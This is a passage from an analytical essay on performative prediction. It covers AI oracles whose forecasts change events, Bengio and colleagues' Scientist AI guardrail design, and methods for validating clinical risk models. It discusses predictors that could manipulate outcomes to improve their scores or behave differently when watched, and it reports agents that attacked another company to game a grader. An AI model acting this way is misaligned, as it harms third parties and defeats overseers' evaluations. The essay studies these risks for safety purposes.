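Rubi and Johannes describe other policies that would do equally well in training. A predictor might report its honest probabilities, or it might report whatever earns the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, these are the same as long as the report can't affect the outcome. Now suppose people read the report, and reporting either 80 or 30 percent would make that the true probability. The score-maximising predictor would report 80 percent, because the expected squared error is 0.16 for that report and 0.21 for 30 percent. Both reports would be honest, so some other feature of the system would determine which one an honest predictor gives.

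Policies can also differ in how far ahead they optimise. A predictor that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would benefit from being asked many easy questions quickly, while one that minimised its total error would do best if people stopped asking. Either might give a slightly worse answer now to get questions it scores well on later. A counterfactual oracle could do this too, by distorting its description of what would happen if its answer went unread in order to change what people ask when they do read it.

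Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the honest policy. All of these predictors must compute the probability of the event. The honest one then reports it, while the score-maximiser needs further calculations that never improved its score in training. They also find it plausible that training will produce a predictor that considers only the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

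The argument from simplicity is reasonable for a system that learns forecasting from scratch, but weaker for one that already plans ahead in other tasks, since it already has much of the extra machinery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists this kind of learned search, in which a model compares possible predictions by their expected scores, as one way a predictor could come to exploit its influence without its developers intending it.

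No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test directly whether trained forecasters exploit their influence. Systems that learn from live events, such as the one in *FutureWorld* (2026), would be natural subjects. *FutureWorld* trains forecasting agents on questions about real events, with a reward equal to minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. It uses the same 500 questions to compare versions from eight consecutive days of training. That comparison measures accuracy, which would improve whether the agents became better at anticipating events or at causing them. To test for influence, researchers would have to publish a random subset of the forecasts, hide the rest and check whether the agents learned to favour forecasts that come true because people read them.

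The closest evidence comes from AI agents. *AI Safety* describes an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, during tests of its agents' hacking skills. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers but believed that an automated grader would reject it, although the grader checked only the answers. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The incident shows that trained systems can act on beliefs about how they are graded, even false ones. It is weak evidence about a predictor that can only output a probability, because these agents had tools and a task to complete.

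### Taking consequences out of the training signal

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent the wrong kind of predictor from forming. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a neural network called the Predictor. Given a question y and context x, it returns a probability, Q(y | x). The scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor, sends it questions and selects which answers to release. The paper sets out requirements and a safety argument but reports no experiments.

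The designers first rewrite their sources as statements that are definitely true. If the Flat Earth Society claims on a web page that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the society made this claim in a certain year. The Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. The designers intend this to make the Predictor explain what people write, including the goals and deceptions behind it, without imitating it.

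The training target is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give after seeing the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed set of n records and P₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data. The training objective, J, measures how far the Predictor is from this target and is zero only when they match. Events after release cannot change the target.

This is the basis of consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues also define mathematically. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. For a predictor Q, let σQ be the predictor that gives the same answers about the relabelled futures. Training is consequence-invariant when each training step t is as likely to turn σQₜ₋₁ into σQₜ as Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. A process that favoured predictors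 for bringing about heads would break this rule, because it would treat a predictor and its relabelled version differently.

The symmetry can prevent a predictor from steering events with its forecasts, as one of their examples shows. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could use its forecasts to steer the marker to position 5. It would forecast a 75 percent chance of a step right whenever the marker was to the left of 5, and 25 percent whenever it was to the right.

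Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give the same chance to a step right from position 3 as to a step left from position −3. The predictor steering towards 5 violates the symmetry because it gives 75 percent to the first step and 25 percent to the second. But the symmetry would allow a predictor that always steered the marker back to 0, since it would give 25 percent to both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are. A bank's failure and its survival are hardly symmetric, so it is unclear how much the rule would forbid in that case.

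### Predicting the effects of an answer

The Predictor is not rewarded for influencing events, but it can still forecast its influence. To do so, it has to distinguish observing an answer from setting one. If it learns that a patient's score was 60 percent, it has evidence that she was already ill. If somebody sets her score to 60 percent regardless of her condition, the score is not evidence of her past health, though it may change her treatment.

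Bengio and colleagues use standard causal inference notation to write the second case as do(Q̃(y | x) = q), where Q̃ is the released answer and q is its value. They require that this intervention change the Predictor's estimates only for later events, and that no training signal flow back through the released answer. They suggest teaching the Predictor about its influence by deliberately creating small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

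The scaffold can then query the predictor about each world separately. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read a forecast, the ideal answers would be 6 if it releases no forecast, 7.8 if it releases a forecast of 6, and 10.5 if it releases a forecast of 10.5. This removes one of the ambiguities that Rubi and Johannes identified, because each question now specifies whether anybody reads the answer. In the 2025 version of the proposal, Bengio and colleagues relied more on imagined worlds in which the AI does not exist or affects nothing.

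A counterfactual oracle gets live feedback on its hidden answers. The Scientist AI gets none, so it has to infer the 10.5 from whatever the dataset contains about how investors respond to forecasts. If its estimate of that response is wrong, nothing in the current training run will correct it.

To choose a forecast, the scaffold looks for a self-consistent one, which satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

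If several answers would be accurate once read, the AI's written criteria might favour the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Correct probabilities would not be a good enough criterion. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which the predicted probabilities are exactly right yet explain none of the variance in outcomes.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate the probability of a specified harm H with and without the release. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Suppose the risk of a bank run is 1 percent without a forecast and 3 percent with it. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 1 the scaffold would withhold the forecast.

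Bengio and colleagues assume here that silence is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. An engineer asking whether a dam will fail tonight would be such a case. The guardrail also relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If the Predictor understated harm in the right places, it could steer the scaffold even while every written rule was followed.

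### How likely is training to produce a dangerous Predictor?

The safety theorem addresses that possibility. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing anything. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The networks that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by their value of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

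The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't exceed that either. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for believing that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, each through 100 critical replies, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

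Bengio and colleagues call these figures illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so tiny because the calculation treats errors as independent. A Predictor with a single general tendency to underrate psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors together. If one network in a million had that tendency, the relevant share would be about one in a million. The pneumonia model described earlier made an error like this, without any coordination, when it gave low risks to asthma patients as a group. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that such networks could be much less rare if dangerous errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little effect on J.

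The case for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so their share could grow only through an accidental link with something training does favour, such as accuracy or coherence. This is plausible for many kinds of harm. The worrying exception would be a skill that makes a Predictor both more accurate and more dangerous. A network that models strategic people well has much of what it would need to behave strategically itself, although that doesn't mean it will.

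Nobody can compute either quantity yet. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. They note that finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but that the search could not prove the claim even if it found none. Random initialisation will almost never produce an accurate forecaster, so simple sampling would reveal little about the bands that a trained Predictor ends up in.

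They add that a Predictor might hold knowledge it can't or doesn't express in words. The design requires it to give explanations that contribute to its probabilities, which should expose some hidden reasoning, but they do not consider the problem fully solved. The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse. It covers only one Predictor at a time, so it does not address how two would respond to each other's published forecasts.

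The theorem also measures harm by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, Pₙ, which depend on the dataset. If the data are misleading about some hazard, even a Predictor that matches Pₙ exactly will be wrong about it. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched Pₙ exactly.

### When later data contain earlier answers

A fixed dataset goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to train a later Predictor on a larger dataset that includes the observed consequences of released answers. This doesn't reward the earlier Predictor, because its training is over. But it could bring back the bias that Liley and colleagues found when clinical scores were retrained on outcomes that earlier scores had changed.

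In the running example, 27 of every 100 patients fall ill if clinicians see no score, and 20 do if clinicians see a score of 27 and treat everyone. Suppose a Predictor learns from old records and releases a score of 27, and developers then add as many new patients to the dataset as it already held. The information the developers recorded determines what the next Predictor can learn about patients whose score nobody sees.

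| What the new records contain | What the data show | Risk if nobody sees a score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 27 percent in the old years, 20 percent in the new | 23.5 percent if the Predictor ignores dates, 20 percent if it follows the trend |
| Outcomes and released scores | 27 percent in the old years without a score, 20 percent in the new years with one | Anywhere from 20 to 27 percent |
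| Outcomes, released scores and a random tenth of scores withheld | In the new years, 27 percent without a score and 20 percent with one | 27 percent |

If only outcomes are recorded, both estimates fall below the cut-off of 25, and clinicians would go back to their own judgement. Recording the scores helps, because the next Predictor can then account for the possibility that the old score caused the improvement. But every patient without a score dates from the old years, so patients may instead have become healthier over time. An ideal reasoner would keep both explanations open, which is better than assuming one of them. Withholding some scores at random would settle the question, whereas more years of the same records would not.

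*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves more generally that recording predictions is not enough to learn their effect if the old model always gave the same prediction for the same X. Suppose an oracle always published each company's unread profit as its forecast. Every company then earned 1.3 times its unread profit. These records fit the true rule (70 percent of the unread profit plus 60 percent of the forecast), but they fit two other rules equally well. In one, forecasts have no effect and companies earn 1.3 times their unread profit. In the other, companies earn 1.3 times the forecast. For a company with an unread profit of 6 and a new forecast of 10.5, the true rule predicts a profit of 10.5, while the other two predict 7.8 and 13.65.

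The paper identifies three situations in which past records can show how predictions affected outcomes. In the simplest, the old predictions contained some randomness. In the second, they fell into a few separate categories. If software flags patients whose estimated risk is above 25 percent, patients at 24.9 and 25.1 percent are nearly identical, but only those at 25.1 are flagged. A jump in outcomes at 25 percent would then show the flag's effect. In the third, the old model may have been much more complex than the direct relation between X and the outcome, so that irregularities in its predictions also appear in the outcomes. The last two methods require assumptions about how smooth or simple the direct relation is. The analysis also assumes that predictions leave X unchanged, which is doubtful for a public oracle that affects the news and prices it later uses as inputs.

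The Scientist AI's notation allows this kind of learning. It labels each released answer with the dataset the answer was based on, and rules out only that the answer caused records in that same dataset. A later Predictor can therefore treat earlier answers as causes of newer records. But labelling an answer as an intervention in the log doesn't mean it was chosen independently of the circumstances.

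The guardrail makes this problem worse because it withholds answers when releasing them looks most dangerous. Suppose it withholds forecasts about ten shaky banks, three of which fail, and releases forecasts about ninety sound banks, one of which fails. A later Predictor might infer that withholding forecasts makes banks fail. This is confounding, as with the regulator who consulted an oracle only about banks that worried her.

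As with the shop's restocking system, a complete log would remove the confounding, but a fixed rule would still violate positivity because it never withholds an answer it classifies as safe. Developers could fix this for safe answers by withholding some at random. So a Scientist AI that learns from the world after release would need something like a holdout set, even though its training has no incentive problem for erasure to solve.

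### Does learning from later records restore the incentive?

Repeated retraining on new records gives different incentives from the live training in *FutureWorld*, though the two might look similar. In the earlier example, a founder's startup has a 10 percent chance of success if an oracle announces 10 percent, and an 80 percent chance if it announces 80 percent. If people read the forecasts during live training, an agent would have a smaller average squared error for announcing 10 percent, so training would favour the announcement that makes the startup more likely to fail.

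A later Scientist AI would see a record that an earlier Predictor announced a 10 percent chance of success and the startup failed. It would learn what tends to follow such an announcement, and would gain nothing from the earlier forecast having been 10 percent rather than 80. If developers left the announcement out of the record, it would learn only that startups like this one usually fail, and it might then repeat the forecast that had made them fail. Poor records can therefore produce a self-fulfilling prophecy even when the AI has no incentive to create one.

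Developers could also restore the incentive. Bengio and colleagues rule out using outcomes after release to choose future Predictors or versions of the current one. A company that sells forecasts would find this rule hard to follow. If its last Predictor did badly after release, its engineers would want to change the design. Over many releases, they would tend to keep designs whose forecasts came true. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and warns that changes to the training regime can reveal it. Selection by engineers between releases could be such a change, even if every training run followed the rules.

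### Can a predictor that never acts learn about causes?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, objects that a system can't work out what causes what from data alone, and needs either causal assumptions or the ability to act and see what happens. The post also argues that developers who let their systems explore will get ahead of those who don't. One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on these would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

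In reply to a similar objection, Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can gather information and use tools under audited rules, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. The Predictor can also learn from other people's experiments. Xu and colleagues, for example, took the effect of statins from existing trials and didn't have to treat anyone themselves.

A different worry, raised in the forum post, is that a perfectly honest system asked how to cure cancer could describe a plan that involves building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail might catch this if the designers had included the resulting harm in H, but removing the Predictor's own incentives wouldn't make the plan safe to follow.

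The objection about causes is strongest for the effects of the Predictor's own answers. Unlike statins, a new Predictor's forecasts will not have been tested in a trial before release. The small practice situations that Bengio and colleagues suggest would provide some evidence, though investors may react differently to a forecast when their own money is at stake. For reliable evidence, somebody would have to vary the released answers at random and record what followed.

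## How can a prediction about a world that rarely occurs be checked?

People usually check a forecast by waiting to see whether it comes true. This works for rain because forecasts don't affect the weather. But when people act on a forecast, they can change the outcome, so this check can make a good forecast look wrong or a harmful one look right.

Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns doctors that a patient with a severe infection will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give her fluids and a steroid, and her blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Their transplant patient, by contrast, died after the hospital withheld ECMO, which made the forecast for that patient look right.

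### Harmful models that pass the usual checks

Statisticians mostly judge a risk model on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 20 percent of people with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the event. It discriminates well if it gives higher risks to people who go on to have the event than to people who don't. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

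The earlier radiotherapy example comes from van Amsterdam and colleagues, who work out when a harmful model will keep a good AUC. In their set-up, a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast, divides patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. Treatment therefore changes for only one group, and any change in the AUC comes from that group.

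Suppose none of a hospital's patients takes a certain drug, and half have a 40 percent risk of a heart attack while the other half have a 10 percent risk. A model identifies the high-risk half, doctors give them the drug, and their risk falls to 20 percent. Heart attacks fall from 25 to 15 per hundred patients. The model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer together.

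Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. Six-month survival is 60 percent for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 percent for those with fast-growing ones. A model predicts these rates correctly, and doctors respond by reserving radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours then falls to 20 percent. Ten more patients per hundred die within six months, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

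Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC can't fall. The model does harm if it leads doctors to stop treating a group that was benefiting or start treating a group that the treatment hurts. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on old records, so good validation results don't rule out harm. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

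In this simple setting, someone who knows the old treatment policy can infer from the AUC whether the model did harm:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
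| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to find out afterwards whether a model caused harm, and they don't recommend it as a plan for new models. It doesn't cover the running example, where clinicians were already treating some patients of each kind.

Calibration is no safer as a guide. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, so a hospital that withdrew every model whose calibration slipped would withdraw all the useful ones. They would rather monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes than predictive performance, which they find is the focus of American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring AI. Since other things also change over time, the best evidence would come from a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others.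 Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. A fall in accuracy may be a sign of success if they nearly always follow it.

A trial of this kind shows whether patients are better off with the model, but not whether the model's predictions are correct for the world they describe. For example, it can't confirm that 27 percent of a group would fall ill if nobody saw a score.

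### Scoring the withheld cases

The most direct way to check that 27 percent is to compare it with the outcomes of patients whose scores the hospital withheld at random. Such patients are usually scarce. With 100 of them, chance alone could put the observed rate between about 18 and 36 percent, so the check couldn't distinguish a true risk of 27 percent from one of 20. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 24 to 30 percent.

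In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) look for a way to use the other patients as well. Their data come from a trial that randomly chose which of 1,518 people leaving a Michigan hospital would get a follow-up phone call. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than its existing score, the LACE index. Because the trial withheld the call itself from the control group, and not just a score, that group's outcomes show the risk of readmission without a call.

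Scoring the models on the control group alone is unbiased but leaves out the 58 percent of patients who got a call. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups includes all patients but can rank the worse model higher. If calls prevent readmissions, this average penalises a model that gives its highest risk scores to the patients whom calls help most, because many of those patients are then not readmitted.

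Chen and colleagues adjust the called patients' outcomes in two ways and average the results. The first uses the control group to estimate each patient's risk without a call. A woman with an estimated risk of 30 percent counts as 0.3 of a readmission and 0.7 of a non-readmission, whatever happened to her. The second starts from each patient's actual outcome and corrects it for the estimated effect of the call.

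The control-group method needed over 1,000 trial patients, 423 of them controls, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the Epic model was better. The adjusted method needed about 200. But these figures come from resampling a single trial, and nobody knows the true difference between the models. The adjustment also replaces some outcomes with estimates, so its results depend on how accurate those estimates are, as Chen and colleagues warn.

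### Reweighting the records

Often the only evidence comes from ordinary records, not a randomized experiment. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) cites a review of 13 studies that predicted risk under a hypothetical treatment plan, none of which had checked how well its predictions performed.

Their own method uses the weighting described earlier to check a model. To check predictions of risk without treatment, the analyst follows each patient only until she starts treatment, then drops her from the data. The analyst weights each remaining patient by one divided by her chance of still being untreated, to make up for the patients dropped.

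Suppose a model gives 200 people an average two-year heart attack risk of 25 percent if they never take a certain drug. Nobody has a heart attack in the first year. At a one-year visit, half of them have high blood pressure, and doctors start most of those on the drug.

| Blood pressure at the visit | People | Still untreated | Heart attacks among the untreated | Weight | Heart attacks after weighting |
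|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Normal | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 105 | 18 | | 50 |

Among the people who stayed untreated, 18 of 105, or 17 percent, had a heart attack. The model predicted 25 percent, so it seems to overestimate risk badly. After weighting, the figure is 50 of 200, or 25 percent, which matches the prediction.

If the records had left out the blood pressure readings, every weight would be the same and the check would return 17 percent. A rival model developed on records that also lacked the readings would probably predict about 17 percent too, and it would pass. So a check on observational records can miss a model's error when the same information is missing from the records used to develop the model. A check on randomly withheld cases avoids this problem.

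Keogh and Van Geloven tested their method on simulated patients, for whom they could also generate "perfect" data in which everyone followed the treatment plan. They compared it with the simpler practice of looking only at patients who followed the plan. When the model was correct, their method's results matched those from the perfect data, while the simpler practice wrongly indicated errors in the predictions for untreated patients. When they made the model overestimate risk, or gave it inaccurate measurements, their method detected the problem. They also deliberately broke the method's assumptions, for instance by leaving a confounder out of the weights. Its results were then biased, but less so than those of the simpler practice in 58 of 64 comparisons.

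They then applied it to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. They fitted the models on 70 percent of the data and checked them on the rest.

| | Without a transplant | With a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.983 | 1.060 |
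| Discrimination (c-index, where guessing gives 0.5) | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The average risks are about right in both columns. The models predict fairly well who will die without a new liver, but are only slightly better than chance at predicting who will do badly with one. Someone deciding who should get the next organ would need to know this, and a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden it. But the "observed" risks are weighted estimates, so they are correct only if the registry recorded the reasons for each transplant.

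The choice of check can change which model looks best. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, simulated a treatment that lowers the outcome and fitted two models. One ignored treatment, and the other used weights to predict what would happen without it. The model that ignored treatment had the smaller average squared error on the observed outcomes, 2.9 against 5.5. In a simulated world where nobody got treatment, the same model's error was 3.6 and the weighted model's was 1.0. Weighting the observed outcomes also gave these correct errors.

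The same reversal appeared in real data on 4,149 Americans eligible for statins, but it was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Boyer and colleagues estimated the error without statins in three ways that should agree, and got 0.085, 0.087 and 0.099 for the weighted model. They take the disagreement as a sign that at least one of the underlying models of treatment or outcome is wrong. Comparing several methods is therefore an easy way to test the error estimates, though none of them would account for a factor that nobody recorded.

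### Does the prediction change anything?

None of this is necessary if a prediction has no effect on events. Researchers can look for such effects in ordinary records, but even a strong association can mislead. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports on BEACON, a hospital model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. In the four hours after an alarm, the rate of testing was 74 percent, compared with 60 percent in randomly chosen control periods. Clinicians were probably ordering tests to confirm the alarms, but the alarms didn't occur at random, and the patients who set them off may have been about to get more tests anyway.

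It is fairer to compare patients just above and just below a fixed cut-off, as described earlier. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that hospitals keep updating. Updating complicates the comparison because earlier patients' outcomes change the model or the cut-off, which affects how doctors treat later patients.

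Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a randomised test that developers can run before they have trained a model. They assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin toss, wait for the outcomes and compare the two groups. Real predictions wouldn't do, because people with high and low scores differ to begin with. If the event occurs in a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other, they estimate that each group needs

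N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases to reach the usual 5 percent level of significance. The same formula works for comparing patients with and without a score. For risks of 20 and 27 percent, it gives about 282 patients per group. But at that size the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would take about 575 per group.

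Small effects take far more cases to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that can't be detected with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". The planned holdout set for pre-eclampsia may be close to such a region. With 12,684 of 400,000 women held out, and risks of 2.35 and 2.03 percent, there would be only about a 65 percent chance of showing that the score made any difference.

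For a real example, they used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect on men was so small that it was detectable in only 9 percent of random samples of 10,000 and 52 percent of samples of 100,000. Because an item's position is not much like a forecast, this mainly shows how hard small effects are to detect.

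In a hospital, withholding scores is easier to defend than issuing random predictions, which would tell doctors that some healthy patients were in danger and some sick ones were safe. Both tests compare averages, so either can miss an influence that helps some people and harms others. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their test can show that predictions influence outcomes but can't rule it out.

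*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones that change only how it comes about. For example, a forecast is operative if it leads doctors to withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway. Comparing death rates would not reveal this influence.

Outsiders can sometimes measure a company's influence without its help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranges search results at random to measure how far a search engine can steer its users' clicks. Researchers could also randomize which AI forecasts people see.

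### What an AI developer could check

The developer of a counterfactual oracle could start by checking its accuracy on hidden answers. Unlike clinicians, she doesn't have to estimate the weights, because she set the probability of hiding each answer. Her difficulty is having too few cases. Suppose the oracle gives each of 30 banks a 5 percent chance of failing, and she hides all 30 answers. If the true chance were 10 percent, an ordinary significance test would miss the error about four times in five.

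She could then compare what happens after hidden and public forecasts. In the experiment with 26 companies, profits were 30 percent higher when the forecast was public. She can therefore divide the profit after each public forecast by 1.3 and use the adjusted figure as an extra check on the hidden forecasts, much as Chen and colleagues use the patients who got a call. This works only if the effect is about the same for every company.

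When a forecast depends on an action, the developer also has to check what it predicts for actions nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every action people might take after reading it, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the others. Ordinary outcomes can test only observational correctness. The dishonest forecaster who rated treatment A at 20 percent, when it cured half of patients, escaped a penalty because the doctor always chose B. If the doctor instead chose A at random for one patient in ten, and the developer gave those results ten times the weight, the false forecast would receive a larger penalty than an honest one.

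The developer could also ask the same question twice, telling the oracle once that people will read its answer and once that they won't. If she asks what a company will actually earn, the answers can differ, and an honest oracle might predict 6 when nobody will read the forecast and 10.5 when people will. If she asks both times what the company would earn with no readers, the answer should be 6 both times, and any difference is a warning. Identical answers would be weaker evidence, because the oracle may not treat what she tells it as true. Li and colleagues found that language models can often distinguish tests from real use.

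None of these checks can establish what goal the oracle has, if it has one. An oracle that behaves differently only when it is nearly certain its answer will be read could have a perfect record on hidden answers. A gap between hidden and public outcomes shows that the answers influence outcomes, but honest answers do that too. The founder's startup has a 40 percent chance of success if the oracle stays silent. An honest report of that figure disappoints investors and lowers the chance to 31 percent, while an oracle that selects for easy predictions could announce 10 percent and thereby lower the chance to 10 percent. Startups would do worse after public answers in both cases. To tell the two oracles apart, the developer would have to look at which answers each gives when several would come true, and whether it favors those that improve its own score.
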